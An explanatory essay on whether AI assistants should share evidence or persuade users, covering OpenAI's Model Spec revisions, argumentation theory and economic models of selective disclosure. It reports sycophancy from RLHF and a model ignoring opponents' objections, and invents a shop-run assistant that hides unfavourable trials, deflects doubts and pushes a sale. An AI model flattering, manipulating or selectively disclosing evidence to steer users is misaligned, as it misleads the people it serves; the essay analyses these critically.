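# Designing AI assistants to share evidence rather than win arguments

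## The choice an assistant faces when it disagrees with a user

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT is a program that holds conversations in ordinary language. It is built on a language model, a neural network trained on a very large body of writing to predict the next piece of text, then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. Users sometimes express false opinions to assistants. An assistant that disagrees can share evidence by laying out the relevant facts and reasons, including those that count against its own view, and leaving the conclusion to the user. It can also try to persuade the user of a conclusion it chose beforehand, by fair or unfair means. The two approaches can look alike, since a persuader may use only true facts and good reasons.

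### OpenAI's rule of 2024 and what replaced it

In May 2024 OpenAI published the first draft of its Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. One of the default behaviours in *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) was "Don't try to change anyone's mind". The assistant should "inform, not influence", and should make users feel heard. OpenAI illustrated the rule with a user who asks whether the assistant knows that the Earth is flat. In the ideal reply, the assistant mentions the scientific consensus that the Earth is roughly a sphere and asks why the user wants to know. When the user insists that the Earth is flat, the ideal reply is "Everyone's entitled to their own beliefs, and I'm not here to persuade you!" The reply OpenAI marked as non-ideal is a plain correction, in which the assistant apologises, refuses to endorse the claim and says that it goes against well-established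 evidence.

The rule was milder than that last exchange suggests. The assistant had already stated the consensus once, and OpenAI wrote that when facts conflict with the aim of not trying to change users' minds, the model should still present the facts and then acknowledge that users can believe what they want. OpenAI also asked for comments on this rule in particular, because it was unsure how much responsibility a model has to avoid reinforcing misinformation, and how anyone should determine what is factual.

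Luiza Jarovsky, the chief executive of an AI training company, wrote on the day of publication that the rule was a slippery slope towards dangerous misinformation, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI releases ChatGPT rule book*. People say "Everyone's entitled to their own beliefs" about taste or religion, so a user who hears it about the shape of the Earth could reasonably take it for a concession. The same polite reply would be far more dangerous if the user had a false belief about a safe dose of paracetamol.

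*On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, makes a different complaint, arguing that if information changes someone's mind, that is a feature. This complaint concerns the rule's wording. Relevant information influences anyone who takes it in, so an assistant cannot inform people without influencing them. The rule makes sense only as a limit on what the assistant aims to do. An assistant may expect a photograph of the curved horizon to change a user's view and still show it because the user asked about the horizon.

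In February 2025, OpenAI replaced the old heading with a chapter called "Seek the truth together." The announcement, *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), credited outside feedback for the revision in general but did not link this change to any particular critic. It described a balance between not steering users with an agenda and giving them critical feedback when appropriate.

The February version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) kept the flat-Earth exchange but edited it. The reply to the user who insists became "Scientific consensus says otherwise, but I'm not here to persuade you!", without the earlier line about everyone's own beliefs. The blunt correction still counted as a violation, but it now answered the user's opening question. OpenAI also added a branch in which the user argues that the horizon looks flat. The assistant explains that the Earth is so large that its surface drops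 only a handful of feet over a few miles, then offers evidence that the Earth is round, such as the way a departing ship's hull disappears before its masts. How much evidence users get therefore depends on whether they give a reason or simply insist.

Under the October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the assistant must never steer the user "in pursuit of an agenda of its own". Steering covers psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts, selectively emphasising or omitting viewpoints, and refusing to discuss controversial topics. A separate honesty rule counts it as "lying by omission" to deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. The February edition allowed white lies that ease a conversation, but OpenAI had ruled them out by October.

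The October text is more hesitant about false claims. OpenAI has the assistant assume that users want to learn and seek the truth, and says that this might include "gently correcting factual inaccuracies". The correction should be brief and never persistent or argumentative, and the assistant should then respect the user's decision. Under a new sentence, the assistant may explain that a theory has no factual support but should not "try to persuade the user". Gentle correction is only a guideline, the document's weakest level of authority, so the context of a conversation can override it. Honesty and objectivity are one level higher, so only explicit instructions can override them.

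The ban on agendas has two exceptions, so it restricts the assistant's own agenda much more tightly than somebody else's. If a user writes that taxes are bad and adds "change my mind", the assistant should argue for taxes, and OpenAI counts a refusal as a violation. A developer who builds a product on the model may also instruct it to argue one side of a political question, and the person using the product may never learn of the instruction. OpenAI accepts this to give developers latitude, though it requires that such customisation in ChatGPT itself not undermine users' ability to form informed opinions.

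The most recent revision, dated 18 August 2026, clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. The company was still adjusting this part of the text more than two years after the flat-Earth example.

All of these editions describe intended behaviour. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec a target that the company's models do not yet fully meet. Training can lag behind revisions to the text, and it can accidentally teach a model to behave in ways the text rules out. This is a reason to look at how models behave as well as at the written policy.

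### Three things the assistant could be trying to do

OpenAI is fairly clear about what an assistant should not aim for when it disagrees with someone, but less clear about what would count as success. With the flat-Earth user, success could mean at least three things, and a short invented reply for each shows how different they are.

Suppose the assistant's aim is to make a user agree less with the claim that the Earth is flat. It might write, "Honestly, you're too sharp for this one. Nobody you respect believes it, and people do notice." This message uses flattery and social pressure and contains no facts about the Earth. It may work, but the problem is that it would work just as well on someone who believed the Earth was round and had fallen in with flat-Earthers.

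Suppose instead the aim is belief accuracy, meaning that the user's belief should end up as close as possible to the truth. Then a good reply could be, "It's very nearly a sphere, about 12,700 kilometres across. I'm reliable on questions like this, so you can take my word for it." A user who simply defers now holds a correct belief but understands no more than before. When a friend points at the flat horizon, that user has no answer, and the next person who sounds confident may change the user's mind back.

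An assistant that aims at understanding tries to help the user see why the claim is false, well enough to explain the reasoning and apply it to a new case. It might write, "If the Earth were flat, everyone on it could see the Pole Star. You could ask someone in Cape Town to look for it tonight. What shape would explain what they tell you?" This reply shows epistemic respect because it treats the user as able to weigh reasons and reach a judgement. But it might not persuade the user at all, even if they follow the argument, repeat it correctly, and work out what it implies for the southern stars. They might still suspect a trick.

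An assistant can move a user towards the better-supported side of a question and still make the user's belief less accurate. Suppose the evidence supports 70% confidence in a claim and the user starts at 60%. An eloquent assistant that raises the user's confidence to 99% leaves it 29 points from the level the evidence supports, up from 10.

Helping users understand is not always the right aim. A parent who asks at midnight how much medicine a child can take needs the correct dose, and a pharmacology lesson would get in the way. People routinely trust doctors and timetables without harm. The case for understanding is stronger when users will later have to defend or revise the belief, or when the assistant might be wrong and the user is the only check on it.

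### What training rewards

A written rule changes nothing until it reaches the model through training. In 2024 OpenAI intended the Model Spec as guidance for the people who carry out reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In outline the method works like this. The model produces two or more answers to the same prompt, and a human rater picks the better one. From many thousands of such choices, engineers train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score. A common way of linking scores to choices is

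P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

so that equal scores predict an even split, and a lead of one point predicts that raters will choose A about 73% of the time. The engineers then adjust the assistant so that its answers earn high scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before.

The score represents raters' approval of an answer. Raters do not see whether the user holds a truer belief a week later or could explain it to a friend. A rater who believes in a flat Earth may well prefer the soothing reply to the one about the Pole Star. Written guidelines can correct for this to the extent that raters apply them and can tell a sound answer from a pleasing one. Where they cannot, RLHF encourages sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Companies combine RLHF with other training, including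 automatic checks of answers to questions with a definite solution, but these checks cannot determine whether a particular user has understood something.

### How researchers measure a change of belief

Most experiments on AI and belief measure the first of the three aims because it is the easiest to measure. Participants rate their agreement with a claim from 0 to 100, talk with an assistant, and rate it again. A control group does the same but talks about an unrelated topic. The researchers assign people to the groups at random, so the groups differ on average only in the conversation they had.

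Suppose that people who lean towards a flat Earth start with an average agreement of 70 in both groups. After the conversation the treated group stands at 55 and the control group at 67. The treated group has fallen by 15 points, but 3 of those would have gone anyway, perhaps because people with extreme ratings tend to give milder ones the second time. The effect of the conversation is 12 points, which researchers usually report as percentage points. (A fall from 70 to 55 is also a fall of 21 per cent, a different and more flattering way to put the same thing.)

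Other studies use a scale from 1 to 7, or several questions at once. To compare results across scales, researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's ratings spread around the average. With a standard deviation of 30, an effect of 12 points is 0.4 standard deviations. In a more uniform group with a standard deviation of 20, the same effect is 0.6, so a larger figure does not necessarily mean that people changed their ratings more.

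An average fall of 12 points can mean that everyone shifted a little or that one participant in six gave up the belief almost completely. Participants may also report the change they think the researchers want. The fall counts as a gain in accuracy only because the shape of the Earth is not in doubt. If the question were the right level of income tax, the same result would show that the assistant had influenced participants, but not whether they were better informed.

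### How far evidence ought to move someone

Bayes' rule gives a standard for how large a change should be. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The rule is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true, divided by how probable it would be if the claim were false.

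Suppose a user gives a round Earth a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. The user then learns that ships vanish hull first and judges this ten times as likely on a round Earth as on a flat one. Multiplying the odds by ten gives 10 to 9, a probability of about 53%. If the user next learns that the Pole Star can't be seen from Cape Town and judges this equally strong evidence, the odds rise to 100 to 9, or about 92%. Multiplying by ten again is valid only if the second fact adds something new. Another photograph of the same ship has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it should barely change the odds.

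A more skeptical user might start at odds of 1 to 999. The same fact about ships, with the same ratio of ten, raises this person's probability from 0.1% to about 1%. Both users have updated as the rule requires, yet one has moved by 43 percentage points and the other by less than one. The size of an average effect therefore does not prove, by itself, whether people reasoned well or badly.

Bayes' rule also allows for deference. Suppose the first user hears no argument, only an assistant's word that the Earth is round, and believes that the assistant gets such questions right 99 times in 100. The ratio is then 99, the odds go from 1 to 9 to 11 to 1, and the user arrives at about 92%, the same figure as with the evidence from the ships and the Pole Star. Ratings taken before and after would be the same for this user as for the one who followed the evidence. To tell the two apart, a researcher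 would have to ask something new, such as what happens to the height of the Pole Star as a traveller heads south.

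## What argumentation theory says about kinds of dialogue

Ratings taken before and after a conversation don't show what happened during it. Argumentation theorists study the conversation itself, asking which moves are fair when people reason with each other, regardless of what they end up believing. Much depends on the purpose of the conversation. A barrister can properly tell the court only what helps the client, but a pharmacist who is that selective with a customer in order to sell pills is cheating.

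### Walton's six types

In 1995 the Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton and the Dutch logician Erik Krabbe sorted conversations that involve reasoning into six types. Each type has a starting situation, an aim that each party pursues and a goal that the parties share. The table below simplifies the wording of their original, which Walton and Macagno (2007) reprinted in *Types of Dialogue, Dialectical Relevance and Textual Congruity*.

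| Type | Starting situation | What each party wants | Goal of the dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Conflicting points of view | To persuade the other | To resolve the conflict by argument |
| Inquiry | Nobody knows the answer | To find a proof or destroy one | To add to knowledge and agree on it |
| Deliberation | A need for action | To influence the outcome | To reach a decision |
| Information-seeking | One person lacks knowledge | To gain, pass on, show or hide knowledge | To spread knowledge |
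| Negotiation | Conflicting interests and a need to cooperate | To get the best deal | To make a deal |
| Eristic (quarrelling) | Antagonism | To hit out at the other and win in the eyes of onlookers | To reach a provisional accommodation |

The types of dialogue are standards for judging conversations. Walton points out in *How the Context of Dialogue of an Argument Influences Its Evaluation* that real conversations often fall short of these standards or mix several types.

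Persuasion is a legitimate type of dialogue on the list. The parties disagree openly, and each knows that the other is defending a thesis. Walton defines rational persuasion strictly. The listener must not already accept the claim but must accept every premise of the argument, and the argument must be valid by criteria the two agreed on at the start. The listener then has to accept the claim or produce a counter-argument. Flattering a flat-Earther fails this test because flattery contains no argument. The point about the Pole Star can pass it, provided the user grants that nobody in Cape Town can see the star.

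The parties' obligations to each other depend on the type of dialogue. Walton writes that a participant in a persuasion dialogue presents only the information that helps to prove one thesis or disprove the other. In deliberation, participants must be willing to share their information and preferences, since they are looking for the best course of action for everyone concerned.

The row for information-seeking includes the word "hide" because interrogation is a subtype, and a suspect may well want to keep quiet. A user who asks an assistant about a medicine is closer to another subtype, expert consultation, in which only one party is an expert. Walton and Macagno also list didactic dialogue, which is meant to turn the layperson into an expert. The difference resembles the one between belief accuracy and understanding, since a consultation can succeed by giving the user the right answer, while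 a lesson must also help the user understand it.

### Shifts that nobody announces

Conversations change type all the time, mostly without harm. In an example Walton borrows from computer science, two people are deliberating about how to hang a picture. They decide they need a hammer and a nail, then negotiate over who will fetch which. The negotiation helps them reach their original goal. But when pay talks between a union and management turn into an exchange of insults, the quarrel gets in the way of a deal.

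Walton judges whether a shift in dialogue is legitimate by looking back at the conversation the parties began. In *Between fallacies and more fallacies?*, Žagar (2018) sets out two questions. The first is whether the new dialogue supports the old goals, at least leaves room for them, or blocks them. The second is whether both parties agreed to the change, or one of them made it alone or forced it on the other.

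A shift from one type of dialogue to another matters because a move that is fair in the first can be unfair in the second. For example, Walton (1993) notes in *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies* that some threats are legitimate tactics in a negotiation. A threat presented as an argument about what is true, however, is a fallacy. A union's warning of a strike is relevant to what a pay deal is worth to the employer, but not to whether the firm's accounts are accurate.

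One-sided argument works in a similar way. People who know they are in a contest expect the other side to leave things out, so they bring their own evidence and discount what they hear. People who ask an expert for information have no reason to do either. An expert who quietly starts to argue for a conclusion takes an advocate's freedom to be one-sided while keeping the listener's trust. Each sentence may be one that an open advocate could fairly say, but the listener isn't allowing for omissions as an opponent would.

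By these tests, a user who writes "change my mind" has agreed to a persuasion dialogue, and an assistant that argues hard is doing what the user asked. A developer's hidden instruction to argue one side of a political question, which OpenAI allows, changes the kind of dialogue without the user's agreement. Telling the user about the instruction would remove much of the objection.

An assistant may also slip into advocacy without being told to. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), an audit of everyday conversations, found logical appeals in about 69% of the baseline conversations, in which researchers had not told the models to persuade. That figure doesn't measure how often illicit shifts occur, because a logical appeal may simply explain an answer the user asked for.

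Frans van Eemeren and Peter Houtlosser doubt that the idea of a shift from one kind of dialogue to another adds much. In *The Contextuality of Fallacies* (2007) they ask why it isn't enough to say that a move is inappropriate in the dialogue the parties are having. They also point out that anyone accused of an unfair move could claim to have been proposing a new kind of dialogue in which the move would be fair. Anyone judging a shift must also first establish what the original dialogue was, which is often unclear. For example, "Should I take this?" can be a request for facts or for help with a decision, and many users want both.

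### The critical discussion and its rules

Van Eemeren and Houtlosser prefer a single set of rules for all argument. The rules come from pragma-dialectics, a theory that van Eemeren developed with Rob Grootendorst. The theory centres on the critical discussion, an ideal procedure for settling a difference of opinion on its merits. One party, the protagonist, defends a standpoint, and the other, the antagonist, doubts it. The procedure tests whether the standpoint withstands those doubts.

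Van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels describe four stages of a critical discussion. In the confrontation stage, the parties make their disagreement explicit. In the opening stage, they identify what they already agree on and decide how to proceed. In the argumentation stage, the protagonist answers the antagonist's criticism, and in the concluding stage, the two establish the result.

Musi, Kokciyan and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Reasonable Parrots*, used these stages to criticise a reply from ChatGPT. They posed as a child who wanted to convince their parents to buy a new smartphone. ChatGPT suggested a strategy, which included finding the right moment, and offered to write a speech. It never asked the child's age (confrontation) or why the child wanted a phone (opening). It argued only one side, and the conclusion was fixed from the beginning.

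As an alternative, Musi and colleagues prompted models to play four parrots that question the user's starting points, rebut arguments, offer other perspectives and point out fallacies. When the child said that all their friends had new phones, one parrot in the version run on Claude 3.7 called this an appeal to popularity. This approach makes the user do more of the reasoning, but the paper gives only sample conversations and doesn't test whether anyone reasons better afterwards. The example is also a little unfair to ChatGPT, because the child had asked for help persuading someone else, and a person who wants help with a letter may not want their own arguments challenged.

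*Ten Rules for Ethical Arguments*, by Jones, Delf and colleagues, adapts the ten rules of the critical discussion for students. Four of them apply to an assistant that disagrees with a user. The freedom rule forbids either party to stop the other from putting forward or doubting a standpoint, including by personal attack. The burden-of-proof rule requires anyone who puts forward a standpoint to defend it if asked. The relevance rule requires the defence to address that standpoint. The closing rule requires a party to withdraw a standpoint if their defence of it fails, and the other party to withdraw their doubts if it succeeds.

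In the voice experiment *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a model evaded the burden of proof. When researchers assigned it an anti-feminist position, it addressed 91.7% of the reasons given by users who agreed with it, but only 24.5% of the concerns of users who did not. When it was assigned the opposite position, that feminism had not gone far enough, it engaged with 82.7% of its opponents' reasons, so it was capable of answering critics. Its training may have left it with little to say for the anti-feminist side, but users who disagreed would only have noticed that their objections went unanswered.

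Early versions of the theory mostly left out the fact that people who argue usually want to win. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser later added an account of strategic manoeuvring, the effort to get the best result for one's own side while remaining reasonable. An arguer manoeuvres by choosing which points to raise, adapting them to the audience and deciding how to present them. This is not wrong in itself, but it "derails" when the wish to persuade overrides the commitment to a critical exchange and the arguer breaks a rule. Derailed moves are easy to miss because they tend to look like sound ones.

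On this account, an assistant may aim to convince a sailor that the Earth is round. It may pick its clearest evidence and put it in terms the sailor would enjoy, provided that it answers the sailor's objections. This is more permissive than OpenAI's instruction that the assistant not try to persuade the user.

Van Eemeren and colleagues acknowledge that data can neither confirm nor falsify their model, because it describes how people ought to argue. They could, however, test whether ordinary people share its standards. In about 50 small experiments covering 24 types of fallacy, participants read short exchanges and rated the last reply from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable). In one exchange, a speaker praises the way a Ford drives, and the other answers, "How would you know? You don't know the first thing about cars." Participants rated fallacious replies as clearly less reasonable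 than sound ones for all but one of the fallacies.

They were more forgiving of some fallacies than others. In a further experiment, 56 secondary-school pupils who had not studied argumentation judged direct personal attacks harshly. But they did not reliably distinguish sound replies from "you too" replies, such as answering criticism of one's statistics by pointing out that the critic's are no better. The researchers also used clear-cut fallacies on topics that were not emotionally loaded, and people who spot a fallacy in someone else's conversation may still miss it in their own.

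A theory of this kind can identify fair conduct, and the experiments suggest that many people would agree with its judgements. But it cannot predict how a discussion will affect a user. Someone may be confused after a perfectly fair discussion, or be bullied into a true belief.

### One question about a supplement, answered in two ways

Five trials have tested a hypothetical herbal sleep supplement. In two small trials paid for by the manufacturer, people fell asleep about ten minutes sooner. The three larger trials found no difference. The supplement also lowers blood pressure slightly, so it can add to the effect of some blood pressure tablets. A user who has slept badly for a month asks an assistant, "Should I take it?"

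In the information-seeking version, the assistant first asks what medicines the user takes and learns that they take a blood pressure tablet. It describes all five trials, including who paid for the small ones. It warns that the supplement could add to the tablet's effect and suggests checking with a pharmacist. "So you think it's useless?" the user asks. "I think it probably does very little," the assistant replies. "The larger trials had a better chance of detecting a real effect, and they didn't find one."

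With that reply, the assistant has stated a standpoint and defended it. The conversation has briefly become a persuasion dialogue, but the user asked for the opinion and it helps with the original question. The user can still decide that ten minutes' sleep is worth a try once the pharmacist has agreed.

In the other version, a shop runs the assistant and has told it to sell. The user does not know this and asks the same question. The assistant answers, "Two clinical trials found that people fell asleep faster." When the user mentions reading about trials that found no effect, it replies, "Those are hard to understand without training, so I'd leave them to the experts." This breaks the freedom rule, since it attacks the user's standing to raise a doubt and leaves the doubt unanswered.

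The user tries again and asks how the assistant knows that the supplement works. It replies, "How do you know it doesn't?", which breaks the burden-of-proof rule. When the user asks whether the supplement is safe with a blood-pressure tablet, the assistant says that 40,000 customers have given it five stars, which is irrelevant to the question. The user then pastes in the results of the three larger trials. The assistant has no answer to them, but it replies, "Interesting! It does work, though. Shall I add it to your basket?" Under the closing rule, it should have withdrawn its claim that the supplement works.

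The opening reply is the hardest to fault. It is true and relevant, and choosing one's best points is ordinary strategic manoeuvring. None of the four rules forbids leaving out three trials that nobody has mentioned yet. Formal versions of the rules have the same gap. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) draws on a system that records each party's public commitments and determines which moves are legal. Such a system could catch an assistant contradicting itself, but it would have no record of evidence that neither party had brought up.

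Walton's idea of a shift explains why the reply is unfair, since the user asked for information and received one side of a case. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser could also judge it unfair, because they accept that the criteria for applying a rule vary with the setting, and a consultation may demand fuller answers than a debate. On either account, the judge has to know what kind of conversation the user thought it was. The reply is also selective disclosure, in which every statement is true but the selection favours one conclusion.

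Real advice is less tidy than either version. Walton reproduces part of a consultation from a study of 30 visits to doctors who treat haemophilia, a bleeding disorder. A patient who also has hepatitis refuses treatment for it. The doctor says that basically all the other patients are having the treatment, "So absolutely you should also do it!" This argument is no better than the child's point about smartphones. But the doctor then asks for the patient's reasons and learns that the patient has always disliked medicines. The doctor puts the chance of success at 80% and promises that they can stop the treatment if the side effects are too severe. The patient agrees to start.

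Walton treats this as deliberation, a type of dialogue the researchers found in 80% of the consultations. The doctor plainly wanted a particular outcome and pressed for it, but the patient knew that, and the patient's objections changed what the doctor offered.

### Whether one-sided arguing can still find the truth

In *Why do humans reason?*, the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber give a reason to welcome one-sidedness, which the discussion so far has assumed should be kept in check. They propose that the function of reasoning is to devise and evaluate arguments meant to persuade. Psychologists usually treat confirmation bias, the habit of looking for support for what one already believes, as a defect. On this argumentative theory, it makes for a sensible division of labour. Each person gathers the best case for one side, and the others, who don't want to be misled, look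 for holes in it.

If that is right, an assistant that argues hard for its own view might be a better partner than one that recites both sides, because the user would have a definite position to challenge. A balanced summary can be dull, and it may give a poor argument more space than it deserves.

But even among people, the benefit depends on someone challenging the argument. In the abstract of *Why do humans reason?* (2011), Mercier and Sperber note that reasoning often leads to distorted beliefs and poor decisions, and explain how reasoning in defence of an opinion can let false beliefs persist. A shared goal may also matter. In *Argumentation as a Collaborative Enterprise* (2022), Felton and Crowell write that studies of adolescents and young adults suggest that arguing to reach consensus leads to better results.

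A conversation with an assistant differs from an argument between neighbours in how much each side knows. Suppose ten independent findings bear on a claim, four in favour and six against. Each favourable finding doubles the odds that the claim is true, and each unfavourable one halves them. Someone who starts at even odds and hears all ten should finish at odds of 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. Two well-informed advocates would bring a listener to that probability, however biased they were, because between them they would mention all ten findings.

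Suppose an assistant argues for the claim to a user who knows only one of the six findings against it. The user weighs four findings in favour against that one, so the odds rise to 8 to 1, or about 89%. If the assistant instead argued against the claim to a user who knew only one of the favourable findings, the odds would fall to 1 to 32, or about 3%. If users take what they hear at face value, their conclusions depend almost entirely on which side the assistant takes.

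Stamina adds to the imbalance. An assistant can answer a twentieth objection as fluently as the first, even late at night when the user is tired. In an argument between people, both sides get tired, and a weak case may fail before the listener is too tired to challenge it. A user who stops replying to an assistant may still have objections but lack the energy to raise them. The closing rule gives the assistant no grounds to count that silence as agreement.

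An assistant has no personal stake or pride to protect, so it could withdraw a defeated standpoint more easily than most people, and it could argue the opposite case on request. But it might also give up a sound standpoint as soon as the user disapproves. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) describes sycophancy as confirmation bias towards what the user wants, without the challenge from others that makes such bias useful. The user and the assistant then argue for the same side, and neither criticises it. The company that runs the assistant may also have a stake even if the program has none, as with the supplement shop.

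*Confirmation Bias as a Cognitive Resource in LLM-Supported Deliberation* (2025) builds on Mercier and Sperber's theory and proposes a limited role for LLMs. Users may accept a model's output without scrutiny, and models are poor at challenging people during a discussion. The paper therefore proposes using models to help people evaluate arguments individually before they meet as a group, where group members can challenge one another. Another option is to have a second AI argue the other side before a judge. Someone alone with one assistant has neither arrangement, so the assistant that made the argument is also left to find most of its flaws.

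## How true statements can mislead, and where influence becomes manipulation

Suppose ten equally strong studies test whether white roof paint cuts the cost of cooling a house. Six support the claim, each doubling the odds that it is true, and four count against it, each halving them. A person who starts at even odds and reads all ten should finish at 4 to 1, a probability of 80%, but one who reads only the six favourable studies will finish at 64 to 1, or 98.5%.

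An assistant that describes only those six says nothing false, and the user does the arithmetic correctly. But the user wrongly treats the six as a random sample, when the assistant chose them for their results.

### What the same six studies are worth

The factor of two would arise if a study supported the claim with probability 2/3 when the claim is true and 1/3 when it is false. A user who knows how the assistant chose the studies can then correct for the choice. If the user knows that there are ten studies and that the assistant mentions every favourable one, a user who hears about six can infer that the other four were unfavourable and return to 80%.

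The correction is different if the assistant has room for only six studies and picks the most favourable. The user then learns only that at least six of the ten were favourable, which would happen about 79% of the time if the claim were true and 7.7% of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 10 instead of 64, and the user's confidence should rise only to 91%. This is above 80% because the assistant might have had seven or more favourable studies to pick from. With thirty studies available, an assistant could find six favourable ones about 96% of the time even if the claim were false, so finding six is almost no evidence for the claim.

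| What the user knows about the six favourable studies | Probability the user should give the claim |
|---|---|
| Nobody selected them | 98.5% |
| The assistant picked the best six of ten | 91% |
| They are the only favourable ones among ten | 80% |
| The assistant picked the best six of thirty | 51% |

The user reads the same words in all four cases. To know which figure is right, they need to know how many studies exist and how the assistant chose among them.

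*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which an informed sender tried to influence a receiver by disclosing verifiable evidence from a larger pool. The results matched the theory's main qualitative predictions, and the design let the researchers measure the effects of selection relative to those of concealment.

### How a sceptical listener can force full disclosure

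In *Good News and Bad News*, the economist Paul Milgrom (1981) modelled a salesman who earns a commission and has several pieces of data about a product. The salesman can conceal any of the data but can't misreport it, perhaps because the buyer can test the product or the law forbids false advertising. Milgrom proved that in equilibrium, when neither party can do better by changing strategy and the buyer acts sensibly on every report, the salesman discloses everything that matters to the purchase, including the bad news.

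Suppose a product's quality is a whole number from 1 to 10, each equally likely, and sellers can prove their number if they wish. If buyers took silence to mean average quality, 5.5, every seller with a 6 or better would show proof. Silence would then mean a number from 1 to 5, with an average of 3, so sellers with a 4 or a 5 would show proof too. That leaves 1 to 3, with an average of 2, so the seller with a 3 gains by showing proof, and then the seller with a 2 does as well. Only the seller with a 1 has no reason to show proof, so buyers can infer that a silent seller has a 1. Economists call this process unravelling.

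A user can apply the same scepticism to the ten studies by counting every study the assistant leaves out as unfavourable, so an advocate gains nothing by hiding evidence. The user reaches 80% whether the assistant mentions only the six favourable studies or all ten. If it mentions only five of the favourable ones, the user counts the other five as unfavourable and stays at 50%.

This protection depends on whether the user can tell that something is missing. Milgrom notes that the buyer in the model can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Few people who ask an assistant about roof paint know how many studies of it exist.

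Scepticism also fails to draw out the less favourable evidence when attention is limited. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only some of the data, and in one equilibrium the salesman always reports the most favourable items that fit within that limit. The buyer knows this and assumes the worst about the rest, but the salesman still has no reason to report anything else. Someone reading a short answer on a phone is in much the same position as this buyer.

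Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, list other obstacles to full disclosure that economists have found. Disclosure may be costly, listeners may be naive, or they may not know whether the speaker has any evidence to disclose. The last obstacle weakens the hope that suspicious users will keep assistants honest. An assistant may leave out an opposing study because its search never found it, and a user who assumes the worst can't tell ignorance from concealment. Ali and colleagues also describe cases in which the speaker gains nothing by disclosing everything. For example, if a shopper proved exactly how much they would pay for a coat, a monopoly seller would have reason to charge that much.

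People are also less suspicious than the theory requires. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had participants play a simple disclosure game. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't heard unless they received repeated feedback. How much senders withheld was strongly related to what they expected receivers to do, and those expectations were accurate on average. Users of an assistant seldom get the feedback that might make them more sceptical, because nobody tells them later what the assistant left out.

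Most of the responsibility therefore falls on whoever chooses the evidence, and presenting both sides is not enough to meet it. Citing one study from each side leaves the user at 50%, 30 points below the correct 80%, while citing only the six favourable ones leaves the user 18.5 points too high. The user would reach 80% if told that six of ten studies support the claim, four don't, and the studies are about equally strong. Real studies differ in size and quality, so a real answer would also have to explain which ones deserve more weight.

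### Choosing what to investigate

A rule requiring speakers to disclose everything they find would solve the problem in the roof-paint example, but they could still choose what to look for. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how much a speaker can gain from that choice, even when the listener reasons perfectly and knows what the speaker wants.

Their example is a prosecutor and a judge. Both start out believing there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict and will convict if the chance of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, including which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but must report the full result. The judge knows how the investigation works.

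With no investigation the judge always acquits, since 30% is below the threshold. A perfect investigation would identify every guilty defendant and lead to convictions 30% of the time. The prosecutor can do better with a test that always incriminates the guilty but also incriminates some of the innocent. Call the proportion of innocent defendants it incriminates x. After an incriminating result, Bayes' rule gives

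probability of guilt = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x)

The judge convicts as long as this is at least 0.5, which requires 0.7x to be no more than 0.3, so x can be as high as 3/7. At x = 3/7, an incriminating result turns up with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6, so the judge convicts 60% of the time, twice as often as with a perfect investigation.

Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. The test incriminates all 30 guilty people and 30 of the innocent ones. Anyone in that group of 60 is as likely to be guilty as not, so the judge convicts them all. The other 40 are certainly innocent and go free. The prosecutor can't get a 61st conviction, because at least half of the people the judge convicts must be guilty and there are only 30 guilty people.

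The investigation has not made the judge's verdicts more accurate, even though nobody has lied to the judge or hidden anything. The judge reaches the right verdict for 70 defendants, convicting the 30 who are guilty and acquitting 40 who are innocent. Acquitting everyone without any investigation would also have been right 70 times.

An assistant that searches the web makes choices like the prosecutor's. It can search for "benefits of white roof paint" or for "white roof paint trial results", and faithfully report the results either way. The user usually knows less than the judge, who at least knows how the test works. Developers could also train models to get better at such choices, and Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, have already trained some on games based on Kamenica and Gentzkow's theory.

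### Belief changes that can be predicted in advance

The prosecutor can't do everything. The judge's belief ends at 50% with probability 0.6 and at 0% with probability 0.4, and the average of those is

0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%

which is where the judge started. The same holds for any listener who follows Bayes' rule and knows how the speaker produces the evidence. Weighted by how likely each result is, the beliefs a person might end up with must average out to the belief that person holds now. Economists put this as the expected posterior equalling the prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that it is the only limit Bayes' rule imposes, since for any spread of final beliefs with the right average there is an investigation that would produce it.

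If I expected tomorrow's evidence to raise my confidence, on average, from 50% to 80%, I would have grounds to be at 80% today. A test result can raise my confidence only if a different result would have lowered it.

The user who takes selected studies at face value breaks this rule. If the claim about roof paint were false, ten studies would still usually include three or four favourable ones. Three are enough to move this user from even odds to 8 to 1, or 89% confidence. The user's confidence goes up whether the claim is true or false, and anyone who knows which side the assistant is on can predict this without knowing anything about paint. So at least part of the change must come from the assistant's choice of what to mention rather than from the evidence.

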